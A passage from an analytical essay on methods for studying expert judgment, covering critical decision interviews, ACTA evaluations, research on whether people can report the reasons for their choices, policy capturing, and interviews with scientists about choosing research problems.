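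Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses in how they assessed the disease. She suggests that the less experienced nurses, who had all been nursing for at least two years, may already have learned these strategies. That is plausible, and five people are too few to show anything but a large difference. The experts may also have been better in ways the interviews missed. For example, a nurse's judgment of the "look" of a baby gets the same entry in the table whether she is good at it or not.

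### How many cues does a firefighter use?

Fire commanders have remained a popular subject. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* describes critical decision interviews with 30 experienced firefighters in the UK and Nigeria. The interviews yielded 41 cues, which the researchers sorted into five types: safety, the nature of the problem, the environment, emotive cues, and incident command and control. Thirty is a respectable number for this kind of research, and because the firefighters came from two countries, the results are harder to attribute to one fire service's training.

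The total of 41 depends on how finely the analyst divides the cues. The colour of smoke and the way it moves could be one cue or two. This matters little to a trainer, who wants the whole list anyway, but a good deal to anyone checking whether two studies found the same thing, as Klein's company discovered when it tested its own shorter method.

### Judging what an expert leaves out

These interviews are usually supposed to improve on an expert's unaided description. Koh, Koedinger and colleagues warn in *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* (2015) that training may be poor when experts leave out steps that have become automatic. Feldon, one of the four authors, had argued this in earlier papers.

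The natural way to measure what experts leave out is to have an expert describe a procedure alone, then interview the expert and count the steps and decisions missing from the first description. The count depends on what the researcher accepts as the complete version. In one common interview method, which Koh and colleagues studied, the interviewer takes the sequence of steps from one expert to the next and refines it each time. This will probably produce a fuller list than any single expert would give. But an expert whose description lacks a step on that list may have forgotten to mention it or may never do it.

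Persistent questioning also tends to make the list longer, whether or not the additions are accurate. An expert who is asked "is there anything else?" for the third time will often find something. Filming experts at work would show which visible steps they actually take, and a fair estimate of omissions probably requires something like that. Film would show less about their decisions, since a surgeon who considers a second approach and rejects it looks the same as one who never thought of it.

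### What training can prove

Many of these interviews are used to design courses, so people may be inclined to judge them by how well the trainees do. In *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method to Derive Nursing Student Training Requirements*, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues combined critical decision interviews with a Delphi study to help design simulation training in which nursing students learn to recognise sepsis in adults. A Delphi study surveys the same panel of experts over several rounds until they reach some agreement. The panel guards against teaching one interviewee's odd habits, but it might also reject an unusual cue that one excellent nurse has good reason to use.

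If students on such a course spotted sepsis sooner than students on the old one, that would be a good reason to run the course, but it would not show that experienced nurses think the way the course describes. A simple checklist can help a beginner even if no expert has ever used it. The new course might also include more practice, or its teachers might be more enthusiastic about it.

A better test would compare two courses of the same length and format that differ only in the source of their content. If the interview-based course worked better, the interviews would have produced more useful content than the alternative, but this wouldn't show that the content describes the experts' own judgments. That evidence is enough for a training designer, but not for someone who wants to learn from the interviews how an expert chooses.

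### Testing the shorter method

Militello and colleagues came closest to comparing sources of content in their 1997 test of ACTA, the shorter method, though they had experts rate the training materials instead of teaching anyone with them. They recruited 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the jobs they would study. Twelve interviewed fire commanders about "size-up", the first assessment of a fire, and eleven interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians about judging which signals are a threat.

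Within each field, the researchers split the students at random into groups matched on age, gender and education. After a shared introduction, one group took the ACTA workshop, while the other planned its questions with no guidance on what to ask. Each student led one interview, watched another, and then produced the cognitive demands table, learning objectives and changes to the manual.

The materials from the ACTA group did well, at least for firefighting:

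| What the raters judged | Firefighting | Electronic warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Table entries that concerned thinking, as opposed to facts or routine actions | 92% | 94% |
| Table content that only experienced people would be likely to know | 95% | 90% |
| Learning objectives that were accurate | 92% | 54% |
| Learning objectives that were at least somewhat important | 95% | 83% |
| Manual changes that were accurate | 89% | 65% |
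| Manual changes that were at least somewhat important | 70% | 93% |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks that ACTA draws out knowledge gained from experience, because the ratings come from a single instructor in each field, who gave one overall percentage for each student's table. More importantly, students who had made up their own questions also received high ratings, and the researchers were surprised to find so few differences between the two groups. One difference was in how able students felt to lead an interview, where the ACTA students averaged 4.18 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 for the others.

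Militello and colleagues offer several reasons for the lack of a clear difference between the groups. With five or six students in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up, and students within a group varied widely in how comfortable they were interviewing. The unstructured group had also learned to fill in a cognitive demands table before interviewing anyone, so some may have used its headings as a list of questions. If so, a short talk about expertise and a blank table may provide much of the benefit. The study can't rule out a moderate advantage for ACTA, but it gives no good evidence of one.

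Accuracy was lower in electronic warfare partly because of terminology. The raters said that in a number of cases a student had used the wrong term, but they could tell what the student must have meant. An interviewer who doesn't know the field can record a sound judgment in words that no practitioner would accept, which is a good reason to read about the field first.

The two electronic warfare instructors also disagreed with each other. They agreed on the accuracy of about 68% of the learning objectives, but on the importance of only 34% of the manual changes. When asked why, they explained that they had served on different types of ship, where the job can be very different, and now taught different courses. The researchers kept the ratings of the instructor with the most recent and extensive time at sea. The accuracy figures of 54% and 65% are therefore one person's opinion, and the other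 instructor would probably have produced different ones. Neither was necessarily wrong, since they seem to have been experts in what were effectively two different jobs.

### Whether two interviewers find the same thing

To see whether ACTA gives consistent results, Militello and colleagues sorted every entry in the students' tables into eight kinds of mental work, such as diagnosis, prediction and planning. All the firefighting tables had entries on analysing the situation and on planning, and all but one had entries on collecting information. The other five categories did not appear consistently. The students had been told to ask about size-up, which consists of collecting information, assessing the situation and making a plan, so the agreement may only show that they followed instructions.

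The researchers then tried to count how many specific entries the students had in common, but gave up because the raters had to guess too much about which entries matched. For example, one student might have written "look of the smoke" and another "color and movement of smoke". The researchers say, from an informal reading, that the students mostly did not produce identical entries.

The researchers fairly point out that each student had heard only two experts, when they normally recommend three to five, and that the students had little time to learn about the field. Those are good reasons to expect better from professionals, but they don't make the result evidence of consistency. The conclusion that the findings "strongly suggest" ACTA is reliable and valid is too strong. The test showed that beginners could use the method to produce material that other experts mostly respected. It didn't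 establish whether two interviewers would arrive at the same material, which the researchers list as a question for future work.

Militello and colleagues also revised ACTA after the test because the students had trouble with several of the questions. They reworded the opening question, dropped one about alternative actions because its answers overlapped with those about novice errors, and put the questions about actions before those about assessing the situation, since people tend to tell stories in that order. These changes are sensible, but they mean that the published figures come from an earlier version of the method.

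### Whether two coders read a transcript the same way

Agreement between coders is easier to test, because both work from the same words after the interview is over. In the study of neonatal nurses, Militello had two raters separately code 24 of the 117 moments. She reports their agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was high for the cues (about 0.81) and the nurse's level of concern (about 0.82). It was lower for whether the nurse suspected the disease (0.74) and for what the nurse did (0.50).

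Actions came last, which is odd because they seem the easiest thing to find in a transcript. The raters may have disagreed about which actions were worth counting, just as analysts disagree about what counts as a decision. All four figures are rough because they come from only 24 moments. Still, the result for cues is encouraging, because cues are what most people want from these interviews.

Militello and colleagues report coder agreement on the ACTA tables as simple percentages. Coders agreed on 74% of entries when sorting them by kind of mental work, and on 81% when sorting them into the three parts of a fire commander's job. The 81% figure somewhat overstates their agreement, because about 62% of the entries belonged to one part, size-up, and two people assigning entries at random in roughly those proportions would agree almost half the time. The coders also worked through batches until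 their agreement was acceptable, and then one of them coded the rest alone. This is a normal and reasonable way to train coders, but the final percentage shows how well two people agreed after practising together, and someone new with the same instructions might well do worse.

### Asking the same expert twice

An expert interviewed again a few months later might not give the same account of a case. Klein and MacGregor think people remember critical incidents well, but they give no figures to support this. Militello and colleagues credit Crandall and her co-workers with several studies of the method's validity and reliability, the earliest from 1987. But writing ten years after that study, they still list as unanswered whether an expert would report the same examples and details if asked again.

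A second interview is also a slightly unfair test of the method's consistency, since the first may change what the expert has to say. Eleven of the experts who took part in ACTA interviews rated whether the session had given them new insights into the mental side of their job, and the average was 3.4 out of 5. Those who learned something would presumably mention it next time, and these additions would make the method look less consistent. Even if an expert gave the same account twice, it could still be inaccurate.

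### The interviewer's own skill

The written guides to these methods describe the steps but give little advice on when to press an expert and when to move on. Koh and colleagues suspected that good interviewers know this without being able to explain it, which would make interviewing an example of the tacit knowledge it is meant to study. They therefore analysed recordings of one expert interviewer in eight sessions with six biologists. They coded each of the interviewer's 473 turns using a list of 31 possible actions, and a turn could receive more than one code.

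Checking was by far the most common. On 171 occasions the interviewer rephrased the expert's answer and asked whether that was right, usually as soon as the expert had finished speaking. The guides recommend doing this only a few times per interview. The interviewer asked for the steps in a procedure 78 times and for the expert's criteria for choosing between options 68 times, but asked what the options were only 19 times. Koh and colleagues think the experts had often mentioned the options already.

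The interviewer also challenged experts by suggesting a plausible shortcut, with questions like "so you would just do X and not Y?" When experts had to explain why Y was necessary, they sometimes remembered a decision they had left out of their first answer. This seems a better question than "did you leave anything out?" because it gives the expert something specific to object to.

When an expert said "determine", "identify" or "decide", the interviewer usually asked about alternatives or how the expert chose between them. For example, "then I determine whether the sample is usable" sounds like a complete step but hides the judgment in it. An answer of the form "if this happens, then I do that" generally meant that the expert had given a proper criterion. Without such an answer, the interviewer probably needed to keep asking. One of the existing guides gives similar advice about phrases such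 as "we just knew".

Koh and colleagues turned these habits into if-then rules that could help to train new interviewers. They worked mainly from recordings of what the interviewer did, supplemented by informal interviews with three expert practitioners, whereas the builders of early expert systems asked specialists for their rules. The rules may still describe one person's style, and Koh and colleagues accept that the constant checking could be a personal habit. The study included no inexperienced interviewers, so it can't show what experts do that others don't, and it did not test whether the checking leads to more accurate results. The coding was only moderately consistent, with an average kappa of 0.55 for the more frequent categories in a single transcript.

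In rough contrast, the students in the ACTA test tended to disagree when asked whether they wanted more interviews because they still lacked information. They averaged 2.8 out of 5, although each had heard only two experts. Militello and colleagues thought the students were too inexperienced to realise how much more there was to find. If that is right, a weak interviewer will stop early and feel satisfied, and readers won't be able to tell from the finished table that anything is missing.

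Skilled interviewers may also differ because they have different goals. The one Koh and colleagues recorded was gathering material for an undergraduate biology course, and sometimes pushed for more options after the expert had already listed several. That makes sense for a course, since students should know all the options, but it would do harm in a critical decision interview. An interviewer who kept asking Klein's fire commanders for other options could easily have concluded, wrongly, that they had carefully compared several. Frequent paraphrasing is risky for a similar reason, because an expert may agree to a neat restatement out of politeness.

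One interviewer also spoke to all six biologists, so any similarity among their accounts may come partly from the questions. A study can check for this by having two interviewers separately question some of the same experts, preferably about the same case, and a third person compare the results. This roughly doubles the interviewing for those experts, who will already have told the story once by the second visit. An easier safeguard is to publish transcripts that include the interviewer's questions.

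## Do people know why they chose as they did?

Two interviewers could get the same account from an expert and it could still be wrong, because experts may not know why they chose as they did. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case for this worry in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, arguing that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and mistake this for remembering.

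In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by took part in what looked like a consumer survey. They examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

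Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes. They admit that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. The test was also odd because the stockings were identical, so there was no good reason to prefer any of them, and anyone who went along with the survey had to come up with one.

Nisbett and Bellows tested the theory more directly. They had women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor, and varied five facts in it, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then said how much each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the effects from a one-line description of each fact. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports matched the true effects almost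 perfectly (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none), but so did the outsiders' guesses (0.98). For ratings of how much they liked her and how sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the readers' reports matched the true effects poorly (correlations between -0.31 and 0.14), and the outsiders did about as badly. Critics later objected to the statistics, reanalysed the data and concluded that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

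Whatever the right analysis, the experiment sets a good standard. A stated reason is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. A researcher who says they picked a project "because it's important and few people are working on it" may be telling the truth, but any colleague could have guessed the same reason.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they were attending to, what they felt and what they planned, and that stated reasons are often right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. They expect people to be bad at identifying the cause when it is something that didn't happen, because absences are easy to overlook. The fire captain who said "the quietness got me" is an exception.

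### Choice blindness

Experiments like the one with the stockings show that a group of people gave the wrong reasons, but not which individuals did. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to solve this problem. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. Each person saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph.

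People noticed the switch at the time on only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Adding those who mentioned it in an interview afterwards brings the figure to 26% at most. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more often than those who had two or five seconds, but it made no difference whether the two faces were alike.

Raters found the reasons people gave for switched and genuine choices equally confident, detailed and emotional, without knowing which were which. Some people cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling. People can therefore give fluent, specific reasons for choices they never made, so an interviewer can't treat fluency as a sign of accuracy. These results don't show that most ordinary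 reasons are invented, though Johansson and colleagues mention this as a radical reading.

One objection is that people noticed the switch but were too polite to say so, since nobody had told them to report anything strange. According to the BPS Research Digest, Johansson said that interviews with the participants afterwards ruled this out. That is reassuring, but the interviews also relied on self-reports, so they are open to the same doubt.

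The same team later repeated the trick with the taste of jam and the smell of tea, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extended the method to investments and pensions. People's financial sophistication helped predict whether they noticed. Those who missed a switch did not necessarily adopt the new choice. Of their responses, 62% still kept to the original preference and 20% implied a significant change.

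These are mostly quick choices with little at stake. A researcher who had spent four months on a project would notice if someone swapped it for another. But in an interview, the researcher may remember the choice correctly and still make up the reason for it.

### What people can report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) accept most of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson review but dispute what they show. In their model, people hold a few items at a time in short-term memory, perhaps four, and can report them. Some of these items pass into long-term memory, and people may or may not be able to retrieve them later. Neither memory holds things a person never attended to, so a person asked about them will guess.

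In mental arithmetic, someone who multiplies 17 by 45 can report getting 315 on the way to 765, but someone who adds 3 and 4 has no steps to report. With enough practice, the first kind of task becomes more like the second. An expert may therefore have less to report than a beginner, which is the most awkward part of the theory for anyone who interviews experts.

Participants in the older experiments also could not have answered many of the questions from memory. In one study, the experimenter told people they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. They had not been comparing themselves with the average at the time, so they could only speculate.

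Both sides cite a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. One solution was to fix a weight to a cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Some had also seen a useless hint first, and all of them credited that one. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention Maier's hint. Those who didn't mention it were people to whom the answer came all at once. Both readings seem fair, and together they suggest that people are better at reporting how they solved a problem when the solution came gradually.

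Ericsson and Simon prefer to collect reports while people are thinking. In a think-aloud protocol, a person says whatever is in their mind as they work, and the researcher records and transcribes it. The person must not explain or justify anything, because explaining requires thoughts they would not otherwise have. Thinking aloud may slow people down a little, especially if they are thinking in pictures, but it should not change the course of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon return to the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining in *How to Study Thinking*, and also ask whether having to explain can help people learn.

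There is good evidence that immediate reports of simple rules are accurate. Dulany and O'Connell had people state a rule before sorting each card in a long series. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, people followed the rule they had stated.

It is less clear whether people know how they solve harder problems. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Poincaré, who had an important idea as he stepped onto a bus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to lead up to it. Ericsson and Simon respond with a study by Durkin, who had people think aloud while working on block puzzles. Some reported sudden insights, but their recordings always contained the steps that led to them. This is a good reason to distrust stories that scientists tell years later, though block puzzles are very different from Poincaré's mathematics.

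van de Wiel (2017), in *Examining expertise using interviews and verbal protocols*, gives similar advice to people who study experts. Interviews are useful for exploring a field, but reports made during a task or just after it are closer to the thinking involved. Her list of methods also includes recording experts as they discuss a problem with each other. That may suit research better than thinking aloud, since nobody can narrate a choice that takes six weeks, but people do argue about such choices in meetings.

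### Which interview questions are safe

One of Ericsson and Simon's conditions is that questions should be about a particular occasion, because a question such as "how do you usually do this?" leads people to theorise. The critical decision method meets this condition very well. Ericsson and Simon single out its ancestor, Flanagan's critical incident technique, as a good example, and quote its request that pilots describe what they "saw, heard, or felt". Letting people first recount the incident without interruption also helps.

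The later questions are more mixed. Hoffman gives exact wording for his "recent case walkthrough", a short form of the method. The comments in the table apply Ericsson and Simon's distinction to that wording.

| Question | Does it ask for a memory? |
|---|---|
| "Where did you get this information?" | Yes. The expert may remember a phone call or a chart. |
| "What information did you need or use to make this judgment?" | Partly. The expert may remember seeing the information, but has to infer that it affected the judgment. |
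| "Did you make a spatial picture in your head?" | Yes, but the expert can agree without remembering one. |
| "Why did you look at the guidance?" | Only if the expert had a conscious reason at the time. |
| "How did you use your knowledge of typical patterns?" | Probably not. The question assumes that the expert used it, and recognition leaves few steps to recall. |

Hoffman improves on the third question by following it with a request to draw the picture. Ericsson and Simon give more weight to a specific answer than to a "yes", because it is harder to give a relevant detail without having had the thought. For the same reason, "what were you trying to do?" is safer than "were you trying to protect the crew?"

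Answers to the method's standard questions about cues and goals are therefore mostly reliable, provided that the expert attended to the cue. An expert can't answer the "what if" questions from memory, because those cases never happened. The answers are still useful because they show what the expert knows now, but an analyst shouldn't present them as a record of what the expert was thinking during the fire.

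Pressing people too hard for an explanation can also lead them to give a wrong one. In one of the experiments Ericsson and Simon review, a boy had learned which patterns meant he would win on a wheel of fortune. He said he didn't know how the winning and losing patterns differed, but the experimenters kept asking until he gave a description, which was wrong. Koh and colleagues saw that their skilled interviewer habitually kept asking until an expert stated a criterion, which could easily produce wrong answers in the same way.

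The theory also casts some doubt on the central finding about fire commanders. The commanders insisted that they had not compared options, but a report that something did not happen is weaker evidence than a report that it did. Ericsson and Simon estimate that people need eight to ten seconds to fix a new item in long-term memory, so a commander who weighed a second option for three seconds might not remember it by the interview. This probably doesn't overturn the finding, because the commanders usually couldn't name an alternative even with help, but they could well have compared options more often than the reported 12%.

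### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking people for their reasons may also affect their judgment. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked from very good to very bad. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings hardly agreed with the experts' (an average correlation of 0.11), while the other students' agreed fairly well (0.55). Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who analyse their reasons think of whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then shift their preference to fit.

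The jam study was small, and agreement with experts is a debatable measure of how well someone judges jam. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons again harmed judgment on a task that suits intuition, but helped on one that suits analysis. Their results give the effect some support, but are also a good reason not to treat it as a general law.

Older studies that Ericsson and Simon review are similarly mixed. In one, clinical psychologists judged two series of patient profiles, and the experimenter asked some of them to explain their judgments during the second. Those who explained took two to three times as long, and the weight they gave each piece of information appeared to shift. In another, people who had to state a principle they had just learned became worse at using it, though a later researcher who asked for less exact statements found no such harm. Teenagers taking a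 reasoning test were slower but did better when they had to say aloud how the figures were alike. The study of psychologists is the most relevant here because they were the only skilled people in these studies. Explaining seems most likely to disturb a judgment that someone normally makes by recognition.

An interview held after a choice can't change that choice, though it might affect the next one. But a researcher who has to write a justification before choosing a project is in much the same position as the students in the jam study. Whether writing it helps or harms the choice probably depends on whether choosing a project is more like tasting jam or more like taking a reasoning test.

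### Choices made months ago

Nisbett and Wilson predict, but do not show, that the reasons people give for their choices become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what really influenced them and fill the gaps with standard explanations. There is good evidence for a related problem.

Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put some of the students into groups of three who agreed about busing, together with a fourth student who was secretly working for the experimenters and had prepared arguments for the other side. Many students changed their minds. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned them that they would check the answers. Students who had not been in a discussion remembered accurately. Those who had supported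 busing and changed their minds recalled, on average, having opposed it. None of them said that the discussion had changed their view.

The accurate students show that people can remember an opinion after two weeks. Changing their minds distorted the other students' memories, and researchers often change their minds about projects. Someone who now thinks a project was a dead end may sincerely remember doubting it from the start. Knowing the outcome makes this worse, because people tend to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was.

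A fire department's log can show when the second engine arrived, but not what doubts the commander had. A research project may have old messages and notes, and when these conflict with the researcher's memory, they are usually better evidence of what the researcher believed at the time.

### Policy capturing

Another way to check a stated reason is to ignore it and look at many choices. In policy capturing, an analyst collects a person's ratings of a large number of options and estimates how much weight the person gives to each feature. The usual model is linear:

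predicted rating = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the option's score on one feature, and each w is the weight of that feature. Analysts usually add a constant for people who rate everything high or low.

Suppose a researcher rates possible projects out of 10. She says she cares mostly about importance and gives it a weight of 0.7, against 0.3 for how soon a project will produce a first result. The analyst scores each project from 0 to 10 on both features, and the researcher rates three of them.

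| Project | Importance | Speed of first result | Her rating | Rating her stated weights predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

Projects A and B differ only in importance. Four extra points of importance raised her rating by 0.8, so the fitted weight is 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2. Projects A and C differ only in speed. Four extra points of speed raised her rating by 3.2, so its fitted weight is 0.8. If her stated weights were right, she would prefer B to C, but she prefers C by a wide margin.

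The analyst can then test both sets of weights on a new project that scores 8 for importance and 3 for speed. The fitted weights predict a rating of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0, and the stated weights predict 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. If she rates the project about 4, she is choosing as though speed mattered most, even if she believes otherwise.

Real ratings are inconsistent, so an analyst needs dozens of them and uses regression to find the weights that fit them best. If the important projects in the sample are also the slow ones, regression can't separate the two weights. Analysts therefore often invent options in which importance and speed vary independently, though this means asking people about choices they don't really face. The analyst must also think of the right features. If the researcher actually picks projects that her best collaborator likes, and he likes quick ones, a model that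 omits his preferences will assign the weight to speed.

A formula might predict someone's choices quite well even if she doesn't weigh and add up factors as the formula does. She may recognise a promising project the way a fire commander recognises a fire, with no weights in mind. Policy capturing can show that a stated reason is a poor guide to what someone chooses, but it is much less able to show how they think, which is what the interview is for.

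### How well stated and fitted weights agree

The early studies mostly compared the two kinds of weight in clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed them in 1971 and concluded that self-insight was poor, with "serious discrepancies" in every study that allowed a comparison. Nisbett and Wilson read the same studies and were struck that nearly all found at least some agreement. This is almost the only evidence of accurate self-report they concede.

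They attribute it to training. Clinicians learn from textbooks that a high score on a schizophrenia scale is a serious sign, so they can state a roughly correct weight by remembering the textbook. To rule this out, they propose asking people for their weights before showing them any cases, or asking what weights the average stockbroker would use. Only accuracy beyond that of these answers would count as self-knowledge. This is an excellent control, and it matters most in a field that teaches an official way to choose, because everyone there can recite the same weights.

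More recent results are more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, as they would when renting a home, and then reported how they had chosen. The average correlation between the weights people said they gave the attributes and the weights fitted to their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Morris and colleagues also allowed for people who use a shortcut instead of weighing everything. Between a third and a half of the participants described their method completely correctly, two to three times as many as would have by guessing. A group of decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their weights.

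This is strong evidence that the most pessimistic view is wrong for choices of this kind. The figures still need to be compared with outsiders' guesses, as in Nisbett and Wilson's control, because an outsider could guess that most people care more about the rent than the colour of the front door. People also had the attributes in front of them and gave their reports soon afterwards, conditions in which Ericsson and Simon would expect accuracy. Researchers don't get a list of a project's attributes, and part of their skill may be noticing which ones matter.

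### What a sincere expert still could not tell

Even an expert who reported their reasons accurately would leave some things out. Collins's division of tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds helps to identify which.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because of how they relate to each other. A sincere expert would tell the interviewer any secrets, and the questions about novices help bring out what the expert takes for granted. Some relational knowledge is easier to point at than to describe, so the interview needs to take place in front of the equipment or the data. The hardest sort to bring out is knowledge that experts don't know is important, such as a habit that a laboratory has always had. No question will reliably reveal it, but an observer might notice it, or a second laboratory might discover it by failing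 without it. With those exceptions, interviews should work well for relational knowledge, and most of what they have uncovered so far seems to be of this kind, such as the nurses' habit of checking the chart for a harmless explanation.

Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. An interviewer can record a cue, such as the spongy roof, and what it means, but can't pass on the ability to feel it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the master baker's judgment of what makes an acceptable loaf. A sincere baker could explain the verdict on any particular loaf, and an interviewer could collect fifty such verdicts. A formula fitted to them might even predict the fifty-first. But customers' ideas of a good loaf change. The baker would learn of the change by talking to them, while the formula would still reflect the old standard.

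## What happened when scientists were interviewed about their research?

When interviewers ask scientists how they choose problems, most say they look for something important that suits their skills and that they have a chance of solving. An outsider could have guessed that answer. It is harder to find out how scientists judge whether a particular problem is important or solvable, and few studies have done so. Two teams came fairly close by adapting the critical decision method to science.

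### Twenty-nine decisions

Price, Kim and colleagues interviewed 52 scientists, engineers and doctors for *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020). They wanted to improve university teaching, because graduates with excellent marks often struggle with the problems they meet at work. They began with 22 informal interviews about expertise. They drew up a list of decisions that people make while solving a problem, based on the first seven interviews, earlier research and their own reflections. They showed this list to the other 15 people and asked what to add or remove. Then they held 31 semi-structured interviews, in which each expert described one or two problems they had solved at work.

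These interviews lasted about an hour, roughly half the usual length for the critical decision method. The experts told their stories with few interruptions and then answered follow-up questions, which sometimes included how a trainee would have approached the problem. Price and colleagues accepted a typical research project, design problem or diagnosis, and did not ask for an unusual or critical case. They also paid less attention to the order of events, and tried to find every decision in the story instead of examining a few closely.

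The changes suit course designers, since a course has to cover the whole job. But they also make the method less revealing than the original. An expert may need only ordinary competence for an ordinary project, and an hour divided among 29 decisions leaves about two minutes for each.

The coders marked a decision as present if the expert stated a choice, described its result, or described an action that implied one. For example, a molecular biologist listed the questions that came up in a gene-editing project, such as which cell to use and which part of the gene to edit. The coders marked this as breaking a problem into smaller ones. They added missing decisions to their list during the first five interviews and found none missing after that. Over the next 11 interviews, they merged entries that described the same thinking at different times, the same decision in different fields, or steps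 within a larger decision. This reduced the list from 42 decisions to 29. They also kept five themes, such as teamwork and intuition, that the experts considered important but weren't decisions.

All 29 decisions had appeared by the fifth semi-structured interview, and the average interview contained 85% of them. Price and colleagues were surprised that the fields overlapped so much, but they had made overlap more likely by drafting the list from 22 earlier interviews and merging decisions that differed only by field. Many of the entries are also very broad. "What are the goals?" and "What information is needed?" would probably come up in accounts of planning outside science too. The list is still useful to a teacher who wants to check that a course leaves nothing out.

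To test the coding, two people separately coded one physics interview and one medical interview. In each interview, they disagreed about one of the 29 decisions (97% agreement). Kappa was 0.72 for physics and 0.84 for medicine. These are good figures, especially since kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer is "yes", as it was here. But two interviews are a very small sample, and the coders only had to judge whether each decision occurred somewhere in an hour of talk.

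### Importance, fit and solvability

Three of the 29 decisions directly concern choosing a problem. In 61% of the interviews, experts discussed what was important in their field; in 77%, whether an opportunity fitted their expertise; and in 74%, whether the problem could be solved.

These percentages understate how necessary the decisions are. The figure for importance rises to 94% when the interviews from medicine and industry are excluded. In those fields, an employer often assigns the problem, or its importance is too obvious to mention. Experts also tend not to mention solvability when they describe a finished project, because they had clearly decided it was worth attempting. They mentioned it more often when they explained why they had abandoned an approach. One biologist's organisms kept crawling off the plate, so the biologist switched to a strain that did this less.

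An earth scientist gave a fuller account of her choice. She wanted to map and date the earliest volcanic rocks connected with what is now Yellowstone. She said that eruptions of this type have played a part in major extinctions, and she explained why the project suited her group. Her reasons are sensible, but the first applies to any eruption of this type, so it can't explain why she chose this one.

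The interviews also suggest that scientists may not choose a problem at any particular moment. Some experts began their stories with the importance of the problem, while others began with a curious observation or a feature of the system that raised questions. They often revised their goals later. A scientist who is asked when they chose a problem may therefore more or less make up a date.

Price and colleagues noticed that experts left out some things they must have done. They seldom mentioned breaking a problem into parts, probably because they did it automatically. Doctors hardly ever mentioned it, although going through the body's organ systems one by one is a basic part of diagnosis. Experts also mentioned odd results less often than expected, because by the time of the interview they had explained them and no longer found them odd. This is a serious gap for anyone studying how scientists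 choose problems, because an odd result often starts a project.

### Which decisions, and how people make them

Price and colleagues coded which decisions the experts made but not how they made them, partly because the "how" varied too much between fields and between people to fit into a common list. They also knew of Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about self-reports, and argued that people can recall an action they chose more accurately than their reasons for choosing it.

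For example, a doctor reconsidered a diagnosis partly because the patient seemed honest. The coders recorded this as a decision about whether to believe some information. They did not need to know whether the impression of honesty had been decisive, and the tests that the doctor's team then ran confirmed that the team had made such a decision.

This is a reasonable way to avoid relying on doubtful memories, but it doesn't address taste. Everybody who does research decides whether a problem is important, including people who are bad at it. Two scientists could make all 29 decisions on every project, and one might still pick much better problems.

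The same team has begun to study the quality of people's decisions. They gave people a realistic situation from their own field and asked them to make some of the decisions on the list. Skilled practitioners gave very similar answers, while students' answers differed from theirs and varied widely. The results are preliminary, and experts who agree can all be wrong, but the approach is promising because it doesn't require anyone to remember their reasons.

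Price and colleagues may also have collected more about taste than they analysed. Their interview guide includes the question "How did you decide to tackle the problem in the first place?", and they arranged to publish redacted transcripts from the experts who agreed. Another team could search the answers for cues.

Price and colleagues found one common element in how the experts decided. Early in every project, the expert adopted what they call a "predictive framework", a simplified mental model of the problem's main features and how they affect one another. An ecologist who studied migration had a model of how environmental conditions and genetic differences between species affect where animals go, and she used it to decide which datasets to include. Experts may judge whether a problem is solvable partly by running such a model forward, much as a fire commander imagines a crew carrying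 out an order, but the interviews weren't detailed enough to show whether they do.

### What made theorists go ahead

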